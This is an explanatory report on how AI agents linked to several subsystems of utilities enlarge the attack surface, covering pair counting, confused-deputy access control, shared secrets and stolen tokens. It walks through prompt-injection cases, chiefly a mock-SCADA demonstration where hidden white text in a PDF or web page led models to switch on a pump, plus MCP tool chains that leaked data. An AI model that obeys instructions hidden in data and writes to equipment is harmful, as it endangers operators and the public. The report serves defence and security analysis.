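# Security of AI Agents That Span Several Subsystems of Critical Infrastructure

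## Industrial control systems and the agents connected to them

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organizations that supply electricity, water, communications and other services a society cannot go without for long. Its operators depend on both information technology (IT), which handles information such as email, billing, work orders and customer accounts, and operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. OT used to run on isolated networks with its own hardware and protocols. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how operators gradually reduced that isolation by adopting ordinary computers, operating systems and network links so that business systems could use OT data and engineers could log in remotely.

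AI agents are a newer link between office networks and control systems. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. If one agent can read an operator's email and also change settings in its control system, the text of an email can affect equipment in the field. The likelihood and possible severity of such an effect depend on how control systems handle commands and how agents produce them.

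### From the operator's screen to the breaker

Suppose an operator at an electricity company wants to open a breaker in a substation thirty kilometers away. She enters the command at a human-machine interface, the screen that displays the state of the network, and it goes to a control server. The screen and server are both part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and control equipment across a region. The server sends the command over radio, fiber, a telephone line or a satellite link to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the substation. A PLC is an industrial computer wired directly to the equipment. At many sites, a similar device called a remote terminal unit does the same job. The PLC opens the breaker, a sensor registers the new position, and the control server collects that reading the next time it polls the site.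 NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of polling intervals, so the operator's screen lags slightly behind the grid.

Many commands, rather than opening or closing equipment, change a set point, which is a target value for pressure, voltage or output. The controller then holds the equipment to that target automatically. It compares each measurement with the set point and adjusts a valve or motor to reduce the difference, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. A single command with a wrong set point therefore keeps causing harm until somebody notices and corrects the set point. Some protection operates below SCADA. Most protective relays, for example, have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control center.

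### Why safety and availability come first

Office network security mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, and staff can restart a server that misbehaves. For operational technology (OT), NIST puts human safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality, because the physical process continues even when operators cannot monitor or control it. One example in NIST's guide involves no attacker. It starts with a fault in the microwave link that a power company's SCADA system uses. Operators lose monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that may affect water treatment plants and pipelines.

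These priorities make OT slow to defend. Operators have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator test a software patch before it is installed, and some equipment runs on operating systems that no longer receive patches. Access controls must not hinder operators during an emergency. Equipment also often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for office computers.

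Age also explains why so many controllers carry out any well-formed command that reaches them. Their protocols date from a time when only trusted machines shared the network. A write command in plain Modbus, a very common open protocol, specifies a device, a register in its memory and a new value, but has no field for a password or signature. In February 2026 guidance quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that many operators still use legacy protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks". Authentication proves who sent a message, and integrity checks show that nobody altered it on the way. Without them, anyone who gets onto the right part of the network can issue commands as if from the control server.

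Secure versions of industrial protocols exist, some dating back to the early 2000s. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) dates the secure variant of Modbus only to 2018 and describes its adoption as limited. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors about the obstacles to adopting secure protocols, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes their answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protection messages have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older processors could sign them in time. They also worried that an expired certificate might cause a device to drop a critical safety message. Some of the resistance arose because many operators mistakenly assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would complicate monitoring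 and troubleshooting. Signing alone is enough to expose a forged command.

Signing commands would help less against a misled agent than against an intruder on the network. If the agent's request goes through the SCADA server, the server signs it like any other, and the PLC receives a bad command with a valid signature. What an agent may command therefore has to be decided above the PLC.

### How an agent reads and acts

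A language model on its own turns text into more text. The program around it makes it an agent. This program assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before its next step, including instructions, messages, documents, earlier results and stored memory. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, for example to read a meter or write a set point. The surrounding program runs the call, adds the result to the context and invokes the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a step limit.

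Take an invented electricity distributor. Many of its customers have solar panels, and on a bright day with little demand their exports push up the voltage on local lines, sometimes far enough to damage appliances. The distributor therefore caps how much power each solar unit may export. Its operations agent works across four subsystems, meaning parts of the company's systems with their own function, data and access rules:

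- in email, it reads messages from vendors;
- in maintenance, it reads work orders;
- in SCADA, it reads voltages, power flows and the output of the solar units, and it can raise or lower the export caps;
- in metering, it reads voltage and consumption at customers' premises.

The agent can change only the caps on the solar units. Whether to lift such a cap is a realistic decision, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies requests to do so on a simulated distribution network, where the voltage must stay within 5% of its nominal value.

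An ordinary morning's work might run like this:

1. The context holds the company's standing instructions and a task: review the export caps on one line.
2. The model produces a call to the email tool. The result is a vendor's message that a software update on nine solar units is complete and they can return to full output.
3. A call to the maintenance tool returns the matching work order, marked closed.
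4. Calls to SCADA and to the metering system return voltages, all comfortably inside the limits.
5. The model produces a write call that raises the nine caps from 20% to 100% of capacity. The SCADA server passes the new caps to the controllers at the solar sites.
6. The confirmation enters the context, and the model writes a short summary for the shift log.

By the fifth step, the agent's context is a single long text containing the company's instructions, a vendor's email and a set of voltage readings in sequence. The agent generates the write call from this entire text.

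*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides a production agent into a planner that forms intentions, an executor that carries them out, and the tools and connectors through which the agent reads and acts. The agent works for a principal (a person, a service or another agent) that has delegated some authority to it. The model itself never logs in to anything, because the credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that a subsystem checks) belong with the executing parts. The email server or SCADA server treats a request from the agent like any other request with a valid login.

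Designs differ in whose login the agent uses. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft engineers built for the company's own network, in which each request carries both the agent's own identity and a token from the human who delegated the task. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the agent no credentials for grid equipment. The agent's proposals go to a separate program, which checks their physical effect and is the only component that can release them.

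Many of the connections between agents and subsystems now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data sources. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of a subsystem and publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and its parameters. The agent's program fetches that list, adds the descriptions to the model's context and forwards the model's calls to the server, which often holds the credentials for the subsystem. The distributor could add metering to an agent that already reads email by configuring one more server. MCP standardizes how requests are sent, but the company needs its own rules and checks to determine whether nine solar units should go to full output this morning.

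### Agents in use in 2026

CISA, the Australian government's cyber security center (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies wrote joint guidance on AI in OT. It uses the Purdue model, a common scheme that ranks an operator's systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to the guidance, conventional machine learning, such as a model that predicts equipment failure, typically works at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. The guidance adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

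Rafy compares five research prototypes of agent systems for power grids and classes four of them as executing actions: GAIA, which optimizes the dispatch of generators; PowerAgent, which runs grid workflows; Grid-Agent, which corrects violations of operating limits; and GridMind, which analyzes the power system. The fifth, ChatGrid, only displays data and answers questions. Grid-Agent tries its actions in a sandbox first, but Rafy found no report that the other three explicitly check an action's physical consequences before releasing it. Xia describes the agents in this line of research as planning and running studies by calling solvers, programs that compute power flows on a model of a grid. Executing a switching action in a solver changes only the simulation, so Rafy's comparison is not evidence that any of the four has operated a real breaker.

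The US government has built testbeds for such systems. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker in July, a joint project of the department's cybersecurity office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support energy operations, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced in April. The department's rationale for Stormbreaker is that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, while an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and environment. Users can vary one or more of these components in a controlled experiment and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The tools the tester supplies determine whether an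 agent can write to the test environment or only read from it. The July announcement includes no results for any model, and because Stormbreaker is a laboratory facility, its release is not evidence that utilities have put agents in charge of equipment.

The most detailed account of production use comes from Microsoft. Malik and colleagues report eight months of operation with more than 20 specialized agents on a network that spans hundreds of datacenters. One of their tables summarizes the agents' write access as "read only", but their full access matrix lets agents write to telemetry services and to corporate and software-development services, subject to rules for each tool. Agents cannot write to the core platform or to network devices. When a device needs a change, the agent requests a playbook, which is a fixed and reviewed sequence of operations that the agent cannot alter. A cloud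 network resembles a telecom operator's network more than a power company's, since a bad configuration can cut off a region but does not create physical hazards such as an over-pressurized pipe.

It is harder to establish what telecom operators themselves have deployed, and research on network operations offers only indirect evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 records on agents for running networks and cloud services. It places these agents on a scale from assistants that only retrieve and summarize, through systems that draft configuration changes, to controllers that make changes continuously and verify the results. The evidence is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis but weaker for configuration changes and closed-loop control, where mistakes do the most damage.

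Press coverage suggests that electric utilities mostly use AI for work that requires no write access to the grid. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and maintenance prioritization. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service. It is unclear from either list how many of these systems are agents and how many are plain forecasting models. Tools closer to the control room may follow. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

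New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the growing use of AI to manage utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes a requirement to report twice a year. Utilities may struggle to complete these reports. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...".

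## Why an agent that spans subsystems enlarges the attack surface

A forged vendor email could lead the distributor's agent to raise the nine export caps, just as the genuine one did. Before the company had an agent, an email could affect the caps only if a person read it and entered a command. The agent gives outsiders a more direct route, which enlarges the company's attack surface. NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

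Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* proposes counting a system's opportunities for attack, instead of its known bugs, to judge whether one version is more secure than another. For an agent, a useful unit to count is an untrusted input paired with a write action it could influence. An untrusted input is something the agent reads that an outsider could write or alter.

### Counting the pairs

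Suppose the distributor gives its agent more tools, so that each of the four subsystems has three untrusted inputs and two write tools:

| Subsystem | Untrusted inputs | Write tools |
|---|---|---|
| Email | message text; attachments; calendar invitations | send a reply; forward a message |
| Maintenance | contractors' notes; inspection reports; suppliers' parts lists | open a work order; close a work order |
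| SCADA | readings from customers' solar units; device names chosen by installers; alarm text from vendors' equipment | set an export cap; acknowledge an alarm |
| Metering | meter readings; meter event messages; customers' notes | request a new reading; edit a customer record |

If the company runs a separate agent in each of the four subsystems, each agent has 3 untrusted inputs and 2 write tools. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 input-tool pairs per agent and 24 in total. A single agent with access to everything has 12 untrusted inputs and 8 write tools. Any of those inputs may be in its context when it calls any of those tools, so it has 12 × 8 = 96 pairs. Of these, 72 connect an input in one subsystem to a write tool in another, which separate agents don't allow. Eighteen of the 72 connect an input in email, maintenance or metering to a SCADA write tool.

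With n subsystems, and with u untrusted inputs and a write tools in each, the formulas are:

- separate agents: n × (u × a) = n·u·a pairs;
- one shared agent: (n·u) × (n·a) = n²·u·a pairs;
- pairs that cross a boundary: n²·u·a − n·u·a = n(n − 1)·u·a.

Sharing an agent therefore multiplies the number of pairs by n, and each new subsystem adds more pairs than the last. If the distributor adds a fifth subsystem of the same size, separate agents gain 6 pairs and the shared agent gains 54. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims more broadly that the attack surface grows with the product of an agent's tools, memory, credentials and other additions rather than their sum. The count supports a narrower claim, that the attack surface grows with the product of inputs and actions.

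When subsystems differ in size, as real ones do, the shared agent's number of pairs is the number of its untrusted inputs times the number of its write tools. Even the agent from the start of the example, which can only set export caps, has 12 pairs. An agent with the same tool and access to SCADA alone would have 3.

The figure of 24 also holds only if the separate agents are isolated from each other. If the email agent can pass text to the SCADA agent, or if both read the same stored memory, an email can influence an export cap in two steps. Memory also allows a delay between the input and the action in a pair, since text that the agent stored on Monday may still be in its context when it writes a cap on Friday.

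Stealing data usually takes one more step, because the agent has to read something private after taking in the hostile text and before sending the result out. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for the parts of such chains. They confirmed that 1,062 tools could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out, but only two could do all three. They then assembled ten chains, nine of which combined tools from different servers. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten tries. A security review that examined each tool separately could have approved nearly all of the tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, likewise describes how each tool may comply with policy while the chain opens a path that no single tool could provide.

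### What the count leaves out

A pair is only an opportunity for attack. The number of pairs doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed, how much harm it would do or what defenses it would meet.

The likelihood of a successful attack varies widely from pair to pair. The one chain that never worked for Zhao and colleagues joined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. They concluded that these tools were too unrelated for the model to combine them naturally, and that chains of related tools succeeded more often. This suggests that the distributor's agent is at greater risk, because it reads vendor emails about solar units to decide on export caps. Severity varies just as much, from the nuisance of a misdirected reply to the damage that lifting the caps on a bright day can do to customers' appliances. Defenses can make a pair harder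 to exploit or remove it, for example if a program outside the agent rejects any cap that would push the voltage too high.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes a different measure, Privilege-Escalation Distance. It treats the system as a graph and measures the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action, on the reasoning that a longer path has more barriers. For the distributor, this distance would probably be the same with four agents as with one, because even a SCADA-only agent has a short path from a customer's solar unit to an export cap. But the shared agent does change individual paths. The path from a vendor's email to a cap used to run through at least one employee, and now runs through the model's context and a tool call.

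### Why a firewall does not detect the crossing

A firewall allows or blocks connections between machines, usually based on their addresses and the type of traffic. The distributor's firewall would block a connection from the mail server to the SCADA server, but it has to let the agent's machine reach both so the agent can do its job. The agent fetches a vendor's email over one permitted connection and, seconds later, writes a cap to the SCADA server over another. No packet travels from the mail server to the SCADA server, so the firewall has no violation to log. The email influences the cap inside the model's context, which no firewall rule covers.

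Inspecting the traffic more closely would help only a little, because raising nine caps to 100% is a legitimate command that the agent issues on ordinary days. The agent can send an identical command whether the email that prompted it was genuine or forged.

Network controls for other kinds of agents have a similar gap. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents in which a proxy limits each agent to a list of approved internet domains. The proxy rejects several tricks for disguising a destination, but it cannot inspect what a connection carries, so an agent can use the whole service behind any approved domain.

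An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so programs exchange results only through explicit channels. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-source agents with the way operating systems protect programs from one another. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, where the output of one tool can influence the next call. Even NemoClaw, which filtered network traffic across all its channels, had this shared context. The four agents are assistants for individual users, not industrial products, but they run the same loop of model, tool call and result as the distributor's agent.

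Government guidance also treats blurred boundaries as a risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent with access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments. This is an example of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

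### The WinCC demonstration

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the pseudonymous security researcher veganmosfet demonstrated an attack that crossed from email to a pump. The researcher installed an open-source MCP server for WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA product. The server lets a model read and write the system's tags, which are named values that stand for measurements and commands. No real plant was involved, because the researcher built a simple imitation of WinCC and connected the server to it.

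In the scenario, an engineer uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, both to work with the SCADA system and for everyday jobs such as summarizing email. An email arrives with a PDF attachment that looks like a request for a salary review, and the engineer asks for a summary. The PDF also contains an instruction to switch on a pump, partly encoded and set in small white type on a white background so that a human reader would not notice it. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4 on the free plan produced a normal summary and a call to the tool that writes tags. The application could have asked for confirmation, but in the scenario the engineer had tired of such requests and clicked "always accept" for tag writes earlier, so the pump command went through without one.

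The test showed only that the command reached the imitation SCADA system. The damage the pump does to several machines is part of a fictional story around the test. It was one researcher's mock-up with a 2025 model, and the write-up omits the number of attempts. A real plant might also have had interlocks, which are conditions built into the controls that stop a pump from starting at the wrong time. The demonstration is good evidence that the path exists, but almost no evidence of how often a current model would follow it.

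The researcher found no bug in the MCP server and attributed the attack to agents' failure to distinguish data from instructions in their context. The article also compares the attack with the "lethal trifecta" of software developer Simon Willison, who warned about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. This attack needed only hostile text in the context and an agent that could act. An attacker who only wants to start a pump does not need the agent to send anything back, so attacking equipment can be simpler than stealing data.

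The article recommends that agents be read-only by default, that every action require the user's explicit confirmation, and that operators treat the agent's context as hostile, especially emails, PDFs and logs. The advice on confirmation is the least convincing, because the scenario already included a confirmation step and the engineer had switched it off.

*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (veganmosfet, 2025), a follow-up published in November, used a home-made agent, a new mock SCADA system and a web page in place of the PDF. All six models tested, from a small one on the researcher's own computer to OpenAI's GPT-5, switched on the pump, even though the agent's standing instructions told them to prefer read-only commands and the description of the write tool warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The same injected text worked on the four open-weight models, while GPT-4o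 and GPT-5 required text written specially for them, and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort. The agent had no permission checks, which made the test easier than a careful deployment would be. Zhao and colleagues tried three fixed styles of prompt and got nothing past GPT-5, so an attacker who keeps adjusting the text may do better than a fixed test suggests.

By November the researcher was giving stricter advice, which was to remove every write tool from the MCP server and also disable writes in the SCADA system itself. Those changes would have protected the pump whatever the model did.

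### People and ordinary software cross boundaries too

An engineer who reads vendor email and has a SCADA login also connects the two subsystems, and attackers often fool people with forged messages. With the same inputs and powers as the shared agent, she would also have 96 pairs. Pirch and colleagues compare a manipulated model to a user who has fallen for a phishing message, and argue that the surrounding system should stay secure in either case.

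This objection is fair when an agent replaces one person who already had all the same access and acted on emails without checking them, because a path between the subsystems already existed. Even then, white text on a white page can influence a model but not a person reading the page, and an agent can process messages when nobody is watching.

The objection is much weaker when the agent combines several people's jobs. At a distributor, one employee might handle vendor email, another might close work orders and a third might set the export caps. A forged email then has to get past all three, and at any handover somebody may phone the vendor to check. An agent that does all three jobs removes those handovers, though it is hard to know how much protection they provide, because busy staff also approve things without looking.

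Ordinary integration software has linked office systems to control systems for much longer than agents have, and it also attracts attackers. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at a water utility in January 2026. The intruder entered the utility's office network and used Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server with an industrial gateway and a SCADA management platform, which passed data between the control systems and the business systems. If an intruder takes control of such a server, every connection it holds is at risk, and an agent with the same connections would pose no greater risk.

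The two are less alike while the integration software is working as designed. A conventional interface might copy the status "closed" from a work order into a SCADA display because its programmers chose that field and that destination. If they wrote ten such links, the interface has ten pairs, and it passes on a contractor's free-text note only if somebody programmed it to. A shared agent starts with all 96 pairs, and the company has to remove the ones it does not want. An attacker has to break into a server to take over a gateway but may need only an email to reach the agent.

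Ordinary programs can also run data as commands. In SQL injection, for instance, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the defenses against SQL injection as mature, but prompt injection in language-model applications as an open problem.

### One guarded agent in place of many connections

There is also a case for sharing one agent across subsystems. Four subsystems that exchange data directly can need up to 12 one-way connections, each with its own credentials and perhaps no current owner. One shared agent needs only four connections, so the company can concentrate on guarding those. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a run-time defense for agents, points out that every action a model originates passes through the agent's harness, the program around the model. The harness is therefore a natural place for checks. CISA's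 joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), likewise advises operators to route new connections through their existing buffer network or jump host (a controlled machine through which remote users must pass).

The pair count gives a rough idea of how well guarded the shared agent has to be. Suppose attackers try every pair once, and each attack succeeds with probability p against the separate agents and q against the shared agent. The expected numbers of successes are 24p and 96q, so the shared agent has fewer only if q is less than p/4, or p/n in general. That is quite achievable if the separate agents are badly neglected. However, the calculation understates the shared agent's risk because it treats all successes as equally harmful, and some of the added pairs lead from an email to electrical equipment. One failure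 in a shared guard can also let attacks through many pairs at once.

The company can do better by blocking pairs outright. If the guard blocks all but 20 of the 96 pairs, the shared agent has fewer open pairs than the four separate agents. This requires tracing each request to the inputs behind it, which is difficult when they have all mixed in one context. *AGATE* describes attacks made of individually legitimate operations, such as reading a file and then forwarding a message. A guard that checks each call separately may allow them all. *AGATE* also notes that a check in the harness may cover the proposed call but miss what a remote service does afterwards.

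The advantage also disappears if the old connections stay in service. A distributor that adds an agent and leaves its 12 direct links running has to defend both. Replacing the links takes work that may never get done during a pilot project, particularly where equipment stays in use for 15 years.

CISA and its partner agencies also encourage a design in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system, so the AI system needs no persistent access to the control network. For the distributor, that would remove all 18 pairs that lead from the other subsystems into SCADA. The agent could still recommend new export caps, but a person or another program would have to set them.

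## How access control fails when an agent acts for others

If the distributor lets its agent set export caps, the distributor depends on access control to stop outsiders from setting them through the agent. Access control determines who may perform which operation on which resource. The SCADA server authenticates a user, then checks whether that user may perform the requested operation.

When a dispatcher types a command at the control desk, it is usually clear who issued it. When the agent sends the same command, several people may have shaped it, including the dispatcher who assigned the task, a vendor whose email the agent read and a contractor who closed a work order the agent read. The SCADA server checks only the account the agent logged in with.

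### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

This problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could tell it which file to write debugging output to. To collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to its own home directory, where the statistics file was.

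The billing file was in the same directory. One customer, who could not write to that file directly, learned its name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters". It had the customer's authority to write the customer's files and Tymshare's authority to write in the home directory, but no means of stating which of the two it was using for a given write. The distributor's agent is in much the same position:

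| At Tymshare | At the distributor |
|---|---|
| the compiler | the operations agent |
| permission to write in the home directory | a SCADA login that can set export caps |
| a customer who names a file | an outsider who forges a vendor's email |
| the name of the billing file | a list of nine solar units |
| lost billing records | caps lifted at the wrong time |

Hardy found fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output in its home directory, but some customers might have had good reason to put it there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more in future. A filter that discards every email about lifting a cap would cause the distributor the same trouble, because it would also discard the vendor's genuine notices. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between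 its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. They could not do the same for the billing file, because they would not have a capability for it.

Capabilities would only partly protect the distributor. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, first formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. They related this to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted operations. The programmers of a compiler decide in advance which capability each line of code will use. But a language model produces its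 tool calls from everything in its context, so a forged email can influence how the agent uses even a narrow capability. If the agent held only a capability for nine caps, the email could not affect a tenth solar unit or a breaker, but it could still get the nine caps lifted on a bright day.

### Permissions broader than the task

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. It is hard to apply to an agent because nobody can list beforehand every step the agent will take, and granting too many permissions is easier. This problem is a central concern of *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released on April 30, 2026. The US National Security Agency's announcement, NSA (2026), lists the guidance's five groups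 of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. The guidance illustrates each group with an invented scenario.

In the scenario on privilege, an imaginary company gives its procurement agent overly broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews that access only once, when it first deploys the agent.

Another scenario is closer to Hardy's compiler. An agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because the system checks only the agent's own permissions.

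A server that checks only the agent's account lets the requester perform any operation that account permits, including those the requester's own account doesn't. If the server allowed only operations that both accounts permit, the insider would gain nothing by going through the agent. The Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe sends both identities with each request, which makes this check possible.

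For the distributor, allowing only operations that both the user and the agent have permission to perform would stop a billing clerk from lifting caps through the agent. It wouldn't stop the forged email, because the dispatcher who asked for a review of the caps and the agent both have permission to set them, and the check doesn't consider who wrote the email.

### One secret for many agents

Companies often find it easier to let several agents share one service account, which is a login for programs rather than people. The account then needs every permission that any of the agents needs. Suppose the distributor has followed the advice to keep a separate agent in each of its four subsystems, and each agent has two write tools, but all four share an account. Anyone who steals the account's key from the email agent can use all eight write tools, including the one that sets export caps. Cancelling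 the key also stops all four agents, so staff may hesitate to do it during an incident.

On October 23, 2025, the security company AppOmni reported to ServiceNow a flaw in its platform, which companies use for IT requests and other internal work. ServiceNow had added a way for outside programs to communicate with its AI agents, and protected it with a fixed secret that was identical for every customer. A program that presented the secret could name a user by email address, and the platform treated everything that followed as coming from that user, without requiring a password or second factor.

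According to AppOmni, impersonation alone carried little risk. An attacker could send a misleading message to a company's support staff but could not read the replies. The risk became serious because ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table of the database. In AppOmni's test, an outsider who impersonated an administrator had this agent create a new account and give it administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but this gave little protection because the impersonator was the one confirming.

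The agent carried out a request from someone the platform took to be an authorized user. No hidden instructions were involved, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Companies that had never put the agent into service were also exposed, because an agent in the "active" state could run without being attached to any chat channel.

ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that on October 30 the company updated most of the installations it hosts. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but that ranking is hard to check. There is no sign that criminals exploited the flaw before it was fixed. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a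 public vulnerability database, includes a January 2026 assessment by CISA that lists no exploitation.

### A permission checked in the morning and used in the afternoon

Some systems save time by checking an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and reusing the result. The guidance's scenario on design and configuration describes how an attacker may exploit this. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier, without much review, and grants the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps using its stored authorizations, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should require a fresh check for each request. The company has done little to separate its agents, so the attacker then moves on to the ones that handle billing and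 refunds.

The same failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose the distributor's agent starts at six in the morning and stores its permission to set caps on a certain line. At ten, a crew begins work on the line and the control room withdraws the permission, but the agent's stored copy is still "allow". If a session lasts eight hours and withdrawals come at random times during it, an outdated permission survives for four hours on average. Checking permission on every call would cut that to almost nothing, but it would add a small delay each time and require the policy server to stay up.

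### Stolen tokens that still work

An agent that uses several subsystems needs a credential for each. Many office systems issue OAuth tokens, which let one service use another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. Anyone who presents such a token gets the access it grants, and some tokens come with a refresh token that can be used to get new ones for months.

Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, held tokens of this kind for its customers' Salesforce accounts, which contained their sales and support records. From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from those accounts, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be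 affected.

The thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software. The law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft, the company behind Drift, later confirmed that intruders had been inside its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens. By that account, the tokens still worked at least five weeks after the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on August 20. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect the two applications but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not suggest that anyone had already stolen tokens.

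The damage could also spread to other systems. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves searched the copied records for passwords and cloud service keys. Support tickets are a good place to look because customers paste passwords and keys into them. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and on August 9 they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. By August 28 Google was advising Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

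The thieves did not have to mislead the chatbot, and they could have stolen the same tokens from any product that stored them, so it would be a stretch to call this an attack on an AI agent. But the distributor's agent would also store tokens, and its tokens would allow more dangerous actions. A thief who had a copy of its SCADA token and could reach the SCADA server could set export caps without going through the language model. Only a check at the SCADA server or below it could then stop the command, because the command would bypass any safeguard in the agent's own program.

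### Approvals that stay in force

People who use agents also grant permissions, often permanently. The engineer in the WinCC demonstration had clicked "always accept" for tag writes. The consent screen for connecting an AI product to an office account works similarly, since one click covers whatever the product, or anyone who steals its token, does later.

That seems to be how an intruder entered the cloud-hosting company Vercel in 2026. Vercel was not a customer of the AI company Context.ai, which offered a consumer product named AI Office Suite. But according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up for the product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings allowed to take effect across its Google Workspace. The intruder, who had broken into Context.ai, then appears to have used a stolen token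 to get into that workspace.

Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. The intruder moved from Vercel's workspace to internal systems and environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep keys. The exposed variables reportedly belonged to a limited number of customers' projects. Vercel (2026) confirmed unauthorized access to certain internal systems and closed the incident on October 16, about six months after disclosing it.

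An employee of the distributor could make the same mistake with an AI tool that summarizes email. The company's inventory of agents wouldn't include the tool, because the security staff didn't install it, yet its supplier would hold an access token for the mailbox that receives vendors' notices. An intruder with that token might read real notices about solar units and use them to write a much more convincing forgery.

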